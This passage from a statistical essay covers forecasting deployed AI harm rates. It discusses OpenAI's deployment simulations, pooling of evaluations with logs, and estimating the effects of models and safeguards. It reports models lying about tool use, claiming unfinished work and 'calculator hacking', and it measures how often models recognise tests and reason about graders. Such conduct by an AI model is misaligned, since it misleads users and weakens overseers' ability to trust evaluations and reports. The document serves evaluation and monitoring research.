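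No rule of this kind can avoid some loss. Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, consider a small randomised trial and a large observational dataset with an unknown bias. Suppose the analyst knew an upper limit on the bias, pooled the data when that limit was below the trial's standard error, and otherwise used only the trial. They prove that, up to a constant factor, no method has a smaller worst-case error. Their thresholding estimator comes close to this performance and does not require the limit, but its guarantee allows extra logarithmic factors. These could easily outweigh the gain here, where pooling at best cuts the error from 5.0 to 2.7.

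Other methods estimate the bias and use that estimate to choose which data to include. *Improving Treatment Effect Estimation in Trials through Adaptive Borrowing of External Controls* (2026) selects outside patients by minimising the estimated squared bias plus variance. In *Semiparametric Efficient Fusion of Individual Data and Summary Statistics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose an estimator that, in large samples, performs as if the analyst knew which outside results to exclude. But they warn that its confidence intervals can contain the true value too rarely when the two populations are similar but not identical, and they offer a resampling procedure to reduce the problem. In this example, the observed gap between the estimates has a standard error of 4.2 per 100,000, and a bias at break-even is no larger than that.

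Giving outside data less weight as disagreement grows may also fail to limit their influence. In a simulation in *Qualify-Then-Borrow* (2026), the outside patients had a 15% response rate, which differed from that of the trial's own controls. As the number of outside patients rose from 50 to 250, the method lowered the weight on the outside evidence only from 0.50 to 0.45. The larger sample made that evidence more precise, so a lower weight did not mean less influence. With 250 outside patients, the estimate had a bias of 3.85 percentage points, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 89.2% of the time.

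### Intervals that allow for a mismatch

A developer who can justify an upper limit B on the size of the bias can build a valid interval by adding B to each side of the pooled one. In the example, the 95% interval from the logs alone extends 9.8 per 100,000 on each side of the estimate, and the widened pooled interval extends 5.3 + B. Pooling gives the shorter interval if B is below about 4.4, which corresponds to a mismatch of half a percentage point in sensitive contexts. If the developer can justify a limit of a quarter of a point on the mismatch, the widened interval extends 7.6 on each side.

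B, the limit on the bias, can't be determined from the data. Chen and colleagues prove that an interval that must be valid for every bias up to B can't be much shorter when the actual bias is small. Adaptive rules can therefore improve the estimate, but they generally can't justify a narrower interval around it. The best evidence for B is probably the gap between testing and deployment rates for earlier models in the same contexts, if the testers, set-up and graders have stayed much the same.

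## How well have pre-release estimates matched deployment?

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, where Williams and colleagues forecast how often new models would misbehave and then measured how often they did. For GPT-5.4, half of the forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the observed rate, but the worst was 21 times too low. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model would have been about as accurate overall.

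The researchers made these forecasts by having each new model answer its predecessor's conversations. One could instead reweight a language model's safety evaluation to match its users' conversations, or pool evaluation grades with graded logs, but no published study appears to have checked either kind of estimate against deployment. OpenAI's results are still relevant to both methods, because Williams and colleagues measured the error from changes in what users ask separately from the error caused by differences between the test set-up and the live service.

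### How the simulation works

In the method Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation, they sample user messages uniformly from a deployed model's traffic and keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix). The new model writes the next response, and an automated grader checks it for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses the grader flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to the new model's real responses. The comparison therefore shows how well the simulation predicts the grader's verdicts, but it can't reveal mistakes the grader makes in both places.

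The prefixes have roughly the users' mix of contexts, so the forecast needs no weights, but harmful conversations are as scarce in the simulation as in the logs. The simulation also covers only one response at a time, and the earlier replies in each prefix come from the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and nine concern the model's conduct, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. The data consist of about 1.3 million conversations: roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The researchers used each predecessor's traffic to forecast all 20 categories for the next release, which makes 60 forecasts across three releases. They made the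 20 for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the outcomes and the other 40 in retrospect.

### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

A developer about to release a model may mainly want to know which harms will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's challenging prompts predicted whether the production rate in each content category would rise or fall. The challenging prompts cover nine of the categories, which gives 27 changes over the three releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 20 of these changes, and the challenging prompts for 16. For the 13 changes in which the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times (92%) and the challenging prompts seven times (54%).

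Much of that gap comes from one category, extremism. No model failed any of the challenging prompts in this category, so the prompts predicted no change at each release, and the researchers counted each tie as an error. Without extremism, simulation predicts the direction of nine of the ten large changes and 17 of all 24 changes, compared with seven and 16 for challenging prompts. Counting ties as errors is fair, since a test that no model fails can't show a change. But the remaining categories give little evidence that simulation predicts direction better than challenging prompts do.

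Some of the changes may also be noise. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the production rate for extremism fell from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000 responses. In samples of about 200,000 responses, that is a drop from about four flagged responses to two, and the simulation's prediction of a fall counts as correct.

### How close were the forecast rates?

Across the 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a log scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's observed rates are used unchanged as the forecast. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

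The table gives nine of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses. The last column applies only to content categories.

| Category | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Simulation | GPT-5.2's rate | Estimate from challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | – |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | – |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
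| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | – |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would predict better than the previous model's rates. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

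This scoring rule penalizes an error of a given factor more in a common category than in a rare one, so three categories largely determine the average. The simulation did far better than the previous rate on lying about tools, and far worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. It would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded. The result is therefore weak evidence that the two methods are equally good, though it shows that the simulation had no clear overall advantage.

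The simulation's estimate was closer than the previous rate to the new production rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less. The first comparison favours the simulation because the previous rate's error is the size of the change, so choosing the categories that changed most means choosing those where the previous rate did badly. A developer can't make that choice before release. Still, the simulation predicted some large changes that the previous rates could not have, such as the threefold rise in lying about tools.

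Five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 missed by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Three of them appear in the table. The other two were for encouraging emotional reliance (forecast 10.6, observed 32.1) and claiming real-world experiences (forecast 15.4, observed 34.5). Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

#### Converting test failures into production rates

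The last column of the table comes from a simple calibration. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating the logarithm of three earlier models' failure rates on the challenging prompts to the logarithm of their production rates, then used it to convert GPT-5.4's failure rate into a predicted production rate. The simulation's prediction was closer to the actual production rate than the calibration's in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047).

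This calibration is the closest the study comes to adjusting an evaluation to deployment, and it has two weaknesses. It fits each line's two coefficients to only three points. It also converts each category as a whole, ignoring which prompts resemble users' requests. For example, GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt on non-violent wrongdoing, which led to an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4. Reweighting by context would work differently, so the calibration's failures aren't evidence for or against it.

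### What the researchers fixed in advance

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the team made the second set without knowing the results, though not entirely before deployment.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake in their code for the challenging-prompt estimates, and correcting it made those estimates more accurate. They also found a transcription error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7 and made the previous rate look like a worse forecast than it was. The table gives the one-sided p-values at each stage.

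| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made the researchers' own method look worse, which suggests they weren't trying to favor it. But they warn that the final result against challenging prompts is not confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts fixed entirely before release did not significantly beat either alternative.

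### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own deployment. This gives three rates for each category:

- A: GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's prefixes, which is the forecast
- B: GPT-5.4 answering its own prefixes in the simulation
- C: GPT-5.4 in production

A and B share a model and a test set-up and differ in their conversations, so A/B measures the error from using old prefixes. B and C share a model and a mix of conversations but differ in set-up, so B/C measures the error from the simulated environment. The forecast's error is the product of the two:

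A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

If A were 10 per 100,000, B were 20 and C were 30, old prefixes would account for a factor of two and the environment for a factor of 1.5. The two errors can also partly cancel if one raises the estimate and the other lowers it.

Prefix error corresponds to covariate shift, though the match is exact only if the context is the whole prefix. Environment error corresponds to conditional shift, because the probability that the same conversation ends in misbehaviour differs between the simulation and the live service.

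The largest errors came mainly from the environment. The researchers calculate that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The extreme case is calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the observed rate was 35.2. Since old prefixes can account for a factor of at most 2.5 or so, the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they had not generated responses through the production software pipeline, a difference they have since removed.

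Reweighting would not have corrected this error, because the simulated harm rate was far too low in every context that involved the browser.

Even so, a factor of 2.5 from the mix of conversations is large compared with the sampling error of a pooled estimate. A harm with a rate of 35 per 100,000 would appear about 245 times in 700,000 conversations, giving a standard error of about 6% of the rate. For the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. The researchers had drawn prefixes from a long window, and concluded afterwards that the most recent traffic might have worked better. However, OpenAI also changed its system prompts during these periods, so not all the weekly variation came from users.

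### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI went on to publish simulated rates for later releases, but has had trouble checking them. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 responses, and warned that the pipeline was experimental and that some estimates had significant biases. By the time GPT-5.6 came out, the pipeline had changed too much for OpenAI to fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the actual rates in deployment.

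The harassment forecast for GPT-5.6 was 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the forecast for GPT-5.5. Most of the drop probably came from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment rather than from the model, because harassment was not among the categories that changed significantly when OpenAI simulated both models with the new pipeline. A developer who pooled grades from before and after such a change would be combining estimates of two different quantities.

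The simulated environment seems to have become more realistic. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content, which is mostly consistent with sampling noise. For misaligned conduct, the median was 1.5, and several errors were too large to be sampling noise.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they read and change files, and a test must not let an unreleased model alter live systems. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the results of the agent's commands, and another to distinguish simulated responses from real ones. At first, this third model mistook the simulated response for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network access, the error rate rose to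 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI simulated its employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.6 and found more high-severity misaligned actions than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size. This agreement is encouraging, but some of the prefixes came from an almost finished version of GPT-5.6, so the simulation did not test a full change of traffic. In September 2026, OpenAI used the same approach on more than 54,000 internal tasks and reported about half as many serious flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6.

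### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs. To see how much accuracy they lose without them, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared with users' consent. They used 100,000 conversations for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production traffic. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

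That loss is smaller than one might expect, given that the WildChat conversations are two to three years older than the traffic they stand in for. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, also note that about two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The researchers had both sets of conversations but did not reweight WildChat to look more like current traffic. Doing so would show how much of the extra error a correction for covariate shift can remove.

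In a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan and Carroll report somewhat larger errors than the paper does. For misaligned conduct, the average error was a factor of 3.6 in the post and 2.5 in the paper when the grader could read the model's private reasoning, and 4.0 and 3.1 when it could not. They attribute the difference to the post's wider set of models, which adds GPT-5 and an older model called o3 to the paper's three. The post also covers 19 categories, including biological risk, and omits two of the paper's 20.

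The post also shows where old conversations give poor forecasts. Six of its categories, including calculator hacking and lying about tools, apply mainly to models that use tools or carry out long tasks. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 for all misaligned conduct, and a few forecasts close to zero may account for much of it. Larger errors in these categories still make sense, because WildChat contains few conversations of this kind. Overlap is therefore poor, and reweighting cannot make up for the missing conversations.

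Even so, WildChat did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the rate seen in deployment. Old conversations can evidently expose a new failure if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

### How often can a model recognise a test?

Because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are. They showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, depending on the type of evaluation. It also classified 5.38% of production conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones.

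These figures are for a model that has been asked the question, which it may not consider while responding to other prompts. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's private reasoning for explicit remarks that it was in an alignment test. They found such remarks in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from alignment evaluations and 0.018% of production transcripts. Reasoning about graders or oversight more generally appeared in 0.84% to 76% of transcripts from traditional evaluations and 0.12% of production transcripts.

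Neither measure shows how much the model's behaviour changed, which determines the bias of a pooled estimate. According to an automated monitor, reasoning about being in a test influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment evaluations than in simulated deployment, but the researchers did not estimate what the failure rate would have been without that reasoning.

The traditional evaluations in this experiment were coding tasks, exam-style questions, and scenarios meant to tempt a model into scheming or cheating, not red-team prompts asking for harmful content. OpenAI's challenging prompts come from real conversations and are probably much harder to recognise as tests, so recognition is unlikely to explain their poor forecasts.

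For pooling, the same figures measure how much the tests and production conversations overlap. Given equal numbers of each, GPT-5.2 would correctly tell them apart about 97% of the time. It relied largely on superficial cues, such as exam formatting or an instruction to produce a file with a particular name. A developer could leave these cues out of the recorded context if they don't affect the model's behaviour, but researchers measure recognition because they suspect that they do.

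### How rare a harm could the study detect?

Williams and colleagues also searched for kinds of misbehaviour that were not on their list. They found none in GPT-5.4's traffic, and they calculated how common a new kind could be without their noticing. They assumed that their automated audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any that was common enough to matter, so each kind could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

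A kind of misbehaviour meets that condition if about 20 cases are expected in the 700,000 conversations. That is a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000, which is the study's detection threshold. The limit would be much lower for a harm that the grader already looks for. If the grader missed nothing, finding no cases in those conversations would put the rate below about 0.43 per 100,000 with 95% confidence.

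The threshold depends heavily on how good the audit is. If the audit needed 50 cases to detect a new kind of misbehaviour, the threshold would rise to about 10 per 100,000. There is little evidence of how good it is. In a retrospective test, the audit would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

Kaur calculates how many evaluation prompts without a failure it takes to shift belief from one harm rate towards another half as large. If the higher rate is 1%, 138 harmless responses halve the odds in its favour. If it is 25 per 100,000, about 5,500 are needed. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a run with no failures can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 per 100,000.

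Kaur's calculation also shows how much evidence a well-designed attack can provide. Suppose an attack works on 90% of attempts if the model is dangerous and 10% if it is safe. One failed attempt is then as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that cause no harm, if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm on the dangerous model and 1 in 2,000 on the safe one. An attack that works equally well on both provides no evidence, however high its success rate. Even strong evidence of safety doesn't provide an estimate of θ, because an attack's success rate doesn't show how often users will try it.

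Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could oversample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards. An earlier section derived this sampling strategy for rare harms.

### What the results imply for pooling

Simulated responses have nearly the same mix of contexts as graded logs, so they are the easiest evaluation data to pool with those logs, and each adds at most about as much information as one graded log. That gain disappears if the simulated environment doesn't match deployment. With equal numbers of simulated responses and logs, a pooled estimate of calculator hacking would have been about 18 per 100,000, roughly half the observed rate, and the additional data would have made the error look smaller than it was.

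Red-team prompts could add much more, but only if testing and use agree more closely than OpenAI has reliably shown. In the two-context example, pooling stopped helping once sensitive prompts failed about 24% more often in testing than in use. The median environment errors for GPT-5.5 were 20% for harmful content, just inside that limit, and 50% for misaligned conduct, well outside it. These errors look larger than they are because they include some sampling noise, but they come from real users' conversations, and testers' prompts would add further differences.

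The closest existing work tests other parts of the problem. Ulichney and Coston corrected for a changed mix of patients in hospital records, and Guerdan and colleagues made a similar correction for ratings of chatbot conversations in research datasets. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) tested whether a change in an evaluation score predicts the change in user behavior, which a company can learn by comparing the two over many past launches. In 183 experiments from the website Upworthy, the relationship was weak even though both were measured precisely, and Schultzberg's decision rule would have required a live experiment for every change.

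Two of Schultzberg's points also apply to harm rates. First, noise in the measurements makes a relationship look weaker than it is. In one of the paper's illustrations, evaluation results explain 60% of the variation in true effects but appear to explain only 24%. Noise probably has the same effect on OpenAI's comparisons for very rare categories. Second, a company that acts on its forecasts stops seeing some of the outcomes. If OpenAI holds back a model because the simulation predicts too much harm, nobody will learn whether the prediction was right, so a record of successful forecasts will come only from models that looked safe enough to release.

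A direct test of reweighting and pooling would need little new data. OpenAI already has failure rates on challenging prompts, its users' conversations, and graded production responses for nine categories and several releases. It would have to record the same context features for prompts and conversations, and reweight the test failures before a release. It could then compare the reweighted estimate, and the failure rate within each context, with the corresponding rates in the later logs.

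## How is the effect of a new model or safeguard estimated?

The effect of a new model is the difference between two harm rates: the rate if the new model handled every deployment conversation, and the rate if the old model did. If m₁(x) and m₀(x) are the new and old models' harm rates in context x, the effect is

τ = Σ p_D(x) [m₁(x) − m₀(x)].

Both models face the same mix of contexts, so τ does not change merely because users start asking for different things. When the definition is applied to a safeguard, "new" means the model with the safeguard switched on.

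Suppose a new model halves both harm rates in the two-context example, to 1% in sensitive conversations and 2.5 per 100,000 in ordinary ones. Then θ falls from 24.95 to about 12.5 per 100,000. Estimating this reduction requires verdicts on both models, but comparing their deployment logs is often misleading.

### Why comparing logs misleads

Users often choose which model they talk to. Anthropic (2026) found in its March 2026 Economic Index report that paying users of its Claude chat service chose Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks but only 45% of educational ones. Such choices can reverse a comparison of harm rates. Suppose each model in the example handles half the traffic, but sensitive conversations make up 1.8% of the new model's share and 0.2% of the old one's. The harm rate in the logs is then about 20.5 per 100,000 for the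 new model and 9.0 for the old, even though the new model is half as dangerous in every context.

Comparing the models within each recorded context would correct this error, but not errors due to unrecorded differences between users. Suppose a fifth of sensitive conversations come from persistent users, with whom the old model fails 6% of the time, against 1% with everyone else. The new model halves both rates. If persistent users account for 36% of the new model's sensitive conversations but only 4% of the old model's, the logs show a higher failure rate for the new model (1.4%) than for the old (1.2%).

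Such differences exist even within narrowly defined tasks. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. About 3 points of that gap remained when it compared people doing the same task. If experienced users also switch to new models sooner, recording the task won't make users of the old and new models comparable.

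A safeguard can choose which model answers a request based on the request's risk. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among others, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but those sessions probably included many of the most dangerous requests. Comparing the two models' logs would therefore make Opus 4.8 look worse than it is. Adjusting for the classifier's decision wouldn't help, because the logs contain no Fable 5 responses to the diverted requests. Anthropic later redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, which the company said flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding, so logs from before and after the change come from different systems.

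Comparing the months before and after a release removes the element of choice, but usage can also change between those months for other reasons. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations in Anthropic's chat service and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, partly because of student holidays and new users. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, adds that marketing campaigns and press coverage often accompany a launch, and that a worldwide release leaves no group of users on the old model for comparison.

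### When deployment verdicts help

Wu and colleagues work out how much deployment data can add in six settings. In each, the developer also has an evaluation in which the choice of model is unconfounded, meaning that within a context, which model is used is unrelated to how likely either model is to fail. An evaluation meets this condition if the developer assigns prompts to models at random. The analysis also assumes covariate shift for both models.

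The last column of the table gives the standard error of the estimated reduction, per 100,000, in the two-context example. The evaluation has 5,000 prompts per model (20% ordinary and 80% sensitive), and there are 100,000 logs. In setting VI, each model handles a random half of the logged conversations.

| Setting | What the deployment logs contain | Choice of model in deployment | Standard error |
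|---|---|---|---|
| I | Contexts | May be confounded | 27.2 |
| II | Contexts and model used | May be confounded | 27.2 |
| III | Contexts and verdicts | May be confounded | 27.2 |
| IV | Contexts, model used and verdicts | May be confounded | 27.2 |
| V | Contexts and verdicts | Always the old model | 16.0 |
| VI | Contexts, model used and verdicts | Unconfounded | 4.6 |

The efficiency bound is the same in settings I to IV, so adding 100,000 verdicts to the contexts does not allow a more precise estimate of τ. The verdicts in setting IV show how often the old model fails for people who chose it, but τ depends on how often it would fail if everyone used it. Without an assumption linking the two rates, the first gives no information about the second. *Efficient estimation and data fusion under general semiparametric restrictions* (Li, 2024) makes the same point about combining randomised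 trials with biased observational data.

Discarding the new model's logs does not turn setting IV into setting V, because the remaining conversations would come only from people who chose the old model. In setting V, the old model handled everyone's conversations.

#### The efficient influence functions

The efficient influence functions for all six settings have the same form. Let k₁(x) and k₀(x) be the expected numbers of usable verdicts on the new and old models in context x. Divided by the total number of observations, the influence function gives these contributions to the error of the estimate:

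- [m₁(X) − m₀(X) − τ]/N from every log
- + (p_D(X)/k₁(X)) [Y − m₁(X)] from every usable verdict on the new model
- − (p_D(X)/k₀(X)) [Y − m₀(X)] from every usable verdict on the old model.

The settings differ only in which verdicts are usable. In settings I to IV, k₁ and k₀ count evaluation prompts alone. In setting V, k₀ also counts the graded logs, and in setting VI both do. As in the derivation for a single model, the pieces are uncorrelated, so the variance is

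Var_D{m₁(X) − m₀(X)}/N + E_D[v₁(X) p_D(X)/k₁(X)] + E_D[v₀(X) p_D(X)/k₀(X)],

where v₁ and v₀ are the outcome variances for the two models.

By this formula, adding logs of the old model reduces the old model's variance in context x by the share of its verdicts there that come from logs. In ordinary contexts that share is 99,000 out of 100,000, so the variance falls from 490 to 4.9, in squared harms per 100,000. In sensitive contexts the share is 1,000 out of 5,000, so the variance falls only from 4.9 to 3.9. The new model's variance does not change until the logs include its conversations.

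In setting VI, the developer could also estimate τ from the logs alone, with a standard error of about 8.7. Adding the evaluation lowers the variance of each model's estimate, as it does for a single harm rate. The models don't need equal traffic. For example, the developer can give the new model 80% of coding conversations and 20% of the rest, as long as assignment is random within each context.

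#### Assumptions that make confounded logs useful

Li shows how to calculate the efficiency bound when an assumption links the biased data to the experiment. One such assumption is that selection depends only on the outcome. Suppose users report harmful conversations 20 times as often as harmless ones, whichever model they used, and the developer grades only reported conversations. In sensitive contexts, the harm rates among graded conversations would be about 29% for the old model and 17% for the new, compared with true rates of 2% and 1%. But the ratio of the odds of harm under the new model to those under the old would still be 0.495, the same as among all sensitive conversations. The developer can therefore use the reports to help compare the models, but not to estimate how common harm is. The odds ratio would be wrong if users reported the new model more readily, or if riskier users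 preferred it.

### The new model is the main source of uncertainty

Before release, a developer usually has plenty of logs from the old model and none from the new one, which is setting V. The table shows ways to use the same 10,000 prompts with the old model's 100,000 graded logs. Variances are again in squared harms per 100,000. Uncertainty about the mix of contexts adds only 0.1 to each total.

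| Use of the prompts | Variance from new model | Variance from old model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 per model, 80% sensitive | 247.5 | 8.8 | 16.0 |
| All to the new model, 80% sensitive | 123.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 |
| All to the new model, 17% sensitive | 35.3 | 24.5 | 7.7 |
| 8,900 to the new model, 1,100 to the old | 39.7 | 14.3 | 7.4 |

With the prompts split evenly, the new model accounts for about 97% of the variance, because only 1,000 prompts show how it behaves in ordinary conversations, while the old model already has verdicts on 99,000 ordinary conversations from the logs. Giving the new model all the prompts lowers the standard error to 12.2, and also choosing their contexts by Neyman allocation lowers it to 7.7. The best possible plan, in the last row, gives 1,100 of the prompts to the old model, all of them sensitive, because the logs contain only 1,000 sensitive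 conversations.

Even the best plan would often miss the improvement. Under a normal approximation, a test at the 5% level would detect a reduction of 12.5 per 100,000 about 40% of the time with the best plan and 12% of the time with the even split. The approximation also makes the even split look better than it is. About 39 times in 40, none of the new model's 1,000 ordinary prompts would fail, and the estimated reduction would be near 15 per 100,000. Otherwise, a single failure would add 99 per 100,000 to the new model's estimated rate and make it look several times as dangerous as the old one.

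A stronger assumption would reduce the standard error much more than a better allocation would. Suppose the developer assumes that the new model multiplies the harm rate by the same factor in every context. The developer can estimate this factor from the 4,000 sensitive prompts given to each model, on which the old model fails about 80 times and the new one about 40. Multiplying the old model's harm rate in the logs by this factor gives an estimate of the new model's rate, and the standard error falls to about 3.5. This also works if testers provoke failures more often than users do, as long as they raise both models' rates by the same proportion. But if the new model halved the harm rate on sensitive prompts and doubled it on ordinary ones, the true reduction would be about 5, while the developer would still estimate 12.5.

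A safeguard's design can justify a weaker version of this assumption. If a classifier intervenes only in sensitive conversations, the model's responses in ordinary ones are the same with or without it, so they cancel out of τ. Suppose the safeguard halves the sensitive rate, which prevents 10 harms per 100,000. Running 5,000 sensitive prompts with the safeguard and another 5,000 without it gives a standard error of about 2.4 per 100,000. A narrow safeguard's effect can therefore be much easier to measure than a new model's, even when the safeguard prevents fewer harms.

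### Running both systems on the same conversations

A developer can also give both models the same conversation prefixes from past traffic, as in OpenAI's replay study. Neither users' choices nor the release date can then bias the comparison, because both models answer exactly the same requests. If Y₁ and Y₀ are the verdicts on one prefix, the variance of their difference within a context is

v₁ + v₀ − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀),

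so pairing reduces noise to the extent that the models fail on the same prefixes. With 100,000 random prefixes, the standard error of the reduction is about 6.1 if the models' failures are unrelated. If the new model fails only where the old one also fails, it is about 3.5.

The gain from pairing depends on how consistently each prompt produces failures. Suppose one sensitive prompt in ten makes the old model fail 20% of the time and the new one 10% of the time, while the rest never cause harm. Pairing then lowers the variance in sensitive contexts by only 12%, because chance usually determines which of the risky prompts fail on a given run. If the same prompts failed every time and the new model fixed half of them, pairing would lower the variance by two thirds.

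Simulating both models seems better than comparing the new model's simulated responses with the old model's real ones, because errors in the simulated environment may cancel. Results from Williams and colleagues give mixed support for this. For harassment, GPT-5.2 had a simulated rate of 37.6 per 100,000 and a production rate of 56.0, while GPT-5.4 had a simulated rate of 36.5. Comparing the two simulated rates suggests a fall of 3%, while comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's production rate suggests a fall of 35%. The production rate rose by 13%. Comparing simulated rates also came closer to the observed change for hate, violence and self-harm, but not for sexual content or non-violent wrongdoing. The observed changes are an imperfect standard because they also reflect changes in what users asked.

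#### Outcomes that depend on the user

If a grader can judge harm from the response alone, replay is enough to compare the models on those prefixes. Other outcomes, such as whether a user acts on bad advice, also require data on how people react. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies this problem with three sources: logs in which users chose the model, a small experiment that assigned models at random, and a simulator that replays any model on stored contexts. The simulator shows what each model would write, and the experiment shows the average outcome of a given response in a given context. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that these two sources together identify each model's average outcome. The logs aren't needed for identification, but they can reduce estimation error.

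That last point is consistent with the finding that confounded verdicts don't lower the bound, because the bound describes large samples. In a small sample, even biased logs can help fit a model of the outcome. Jin and Syrgkanis found this when they used 2,000 simulated logs to choose the best of 20 models for summarising each news article. With 20 randomised outcomes, the best method that used logs fell short of the ideal choice by 0.0128 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomised outcomes, the experiment alone was slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. The outputs were real, but the researchers constructed both the users' choices and the experiment, and they advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised test.

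### What replay misses when users adapt

Replay holds the user's side of the conversation fixed, but a new model can change what users do next. Suppose the new model fails on 1% of sensitive requests instead of 2%, but refuses in a way that prompts users to try a second time. If the two attempts are independent, the chance of harm in the conversation is 1.99%, almost the same as with the old model. Replaying one response would still make the risk appear to be halved. The proof by Jin and Syrgkanis excludes such cases because it assumes that a user's unrecorded traits don't affect what the model writes, whereas over several turns those traits affect it through the user's replies.

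Users may also bring different requests to a more capable model. If the sensitive share of traffic grew from 1% to 1.5% after the release, the new model's harm rate would be about 17.5 per 100,000, and the reduction would be 7.5 instead of 12.5. τ would still be 12.5 because it holds the traffic fixed, but a developer deciding whether to release the model also needs the total effect, which includes changes in how people use it.

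A language model could play the user in later turns, but this could reintroduce the confounding that replay was meant to remove. *The Illusion of Intervention*, a 2026 paper on simulated experiments, reports that telling a language model which treatment its simulated person received can change what kind of person it simulates. In the paper's tests across models and datasets, the treatment groups differed in traits and opinions that the treatment could not have affected. In a simulation of chatbot users, those talking to the new model might therefore be more technical or more persistent from the start.

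### A staged random release

In a staged random release, the developer gives the new model to a random group of users and keeps the others on the old one for the same period. Marketing, news and holidays then affect both groups alike, and the new model's users have time to change their behaviour. The developer should randomise by user rather than by conversation, because someone who switches between models may carry habits from one to the other.

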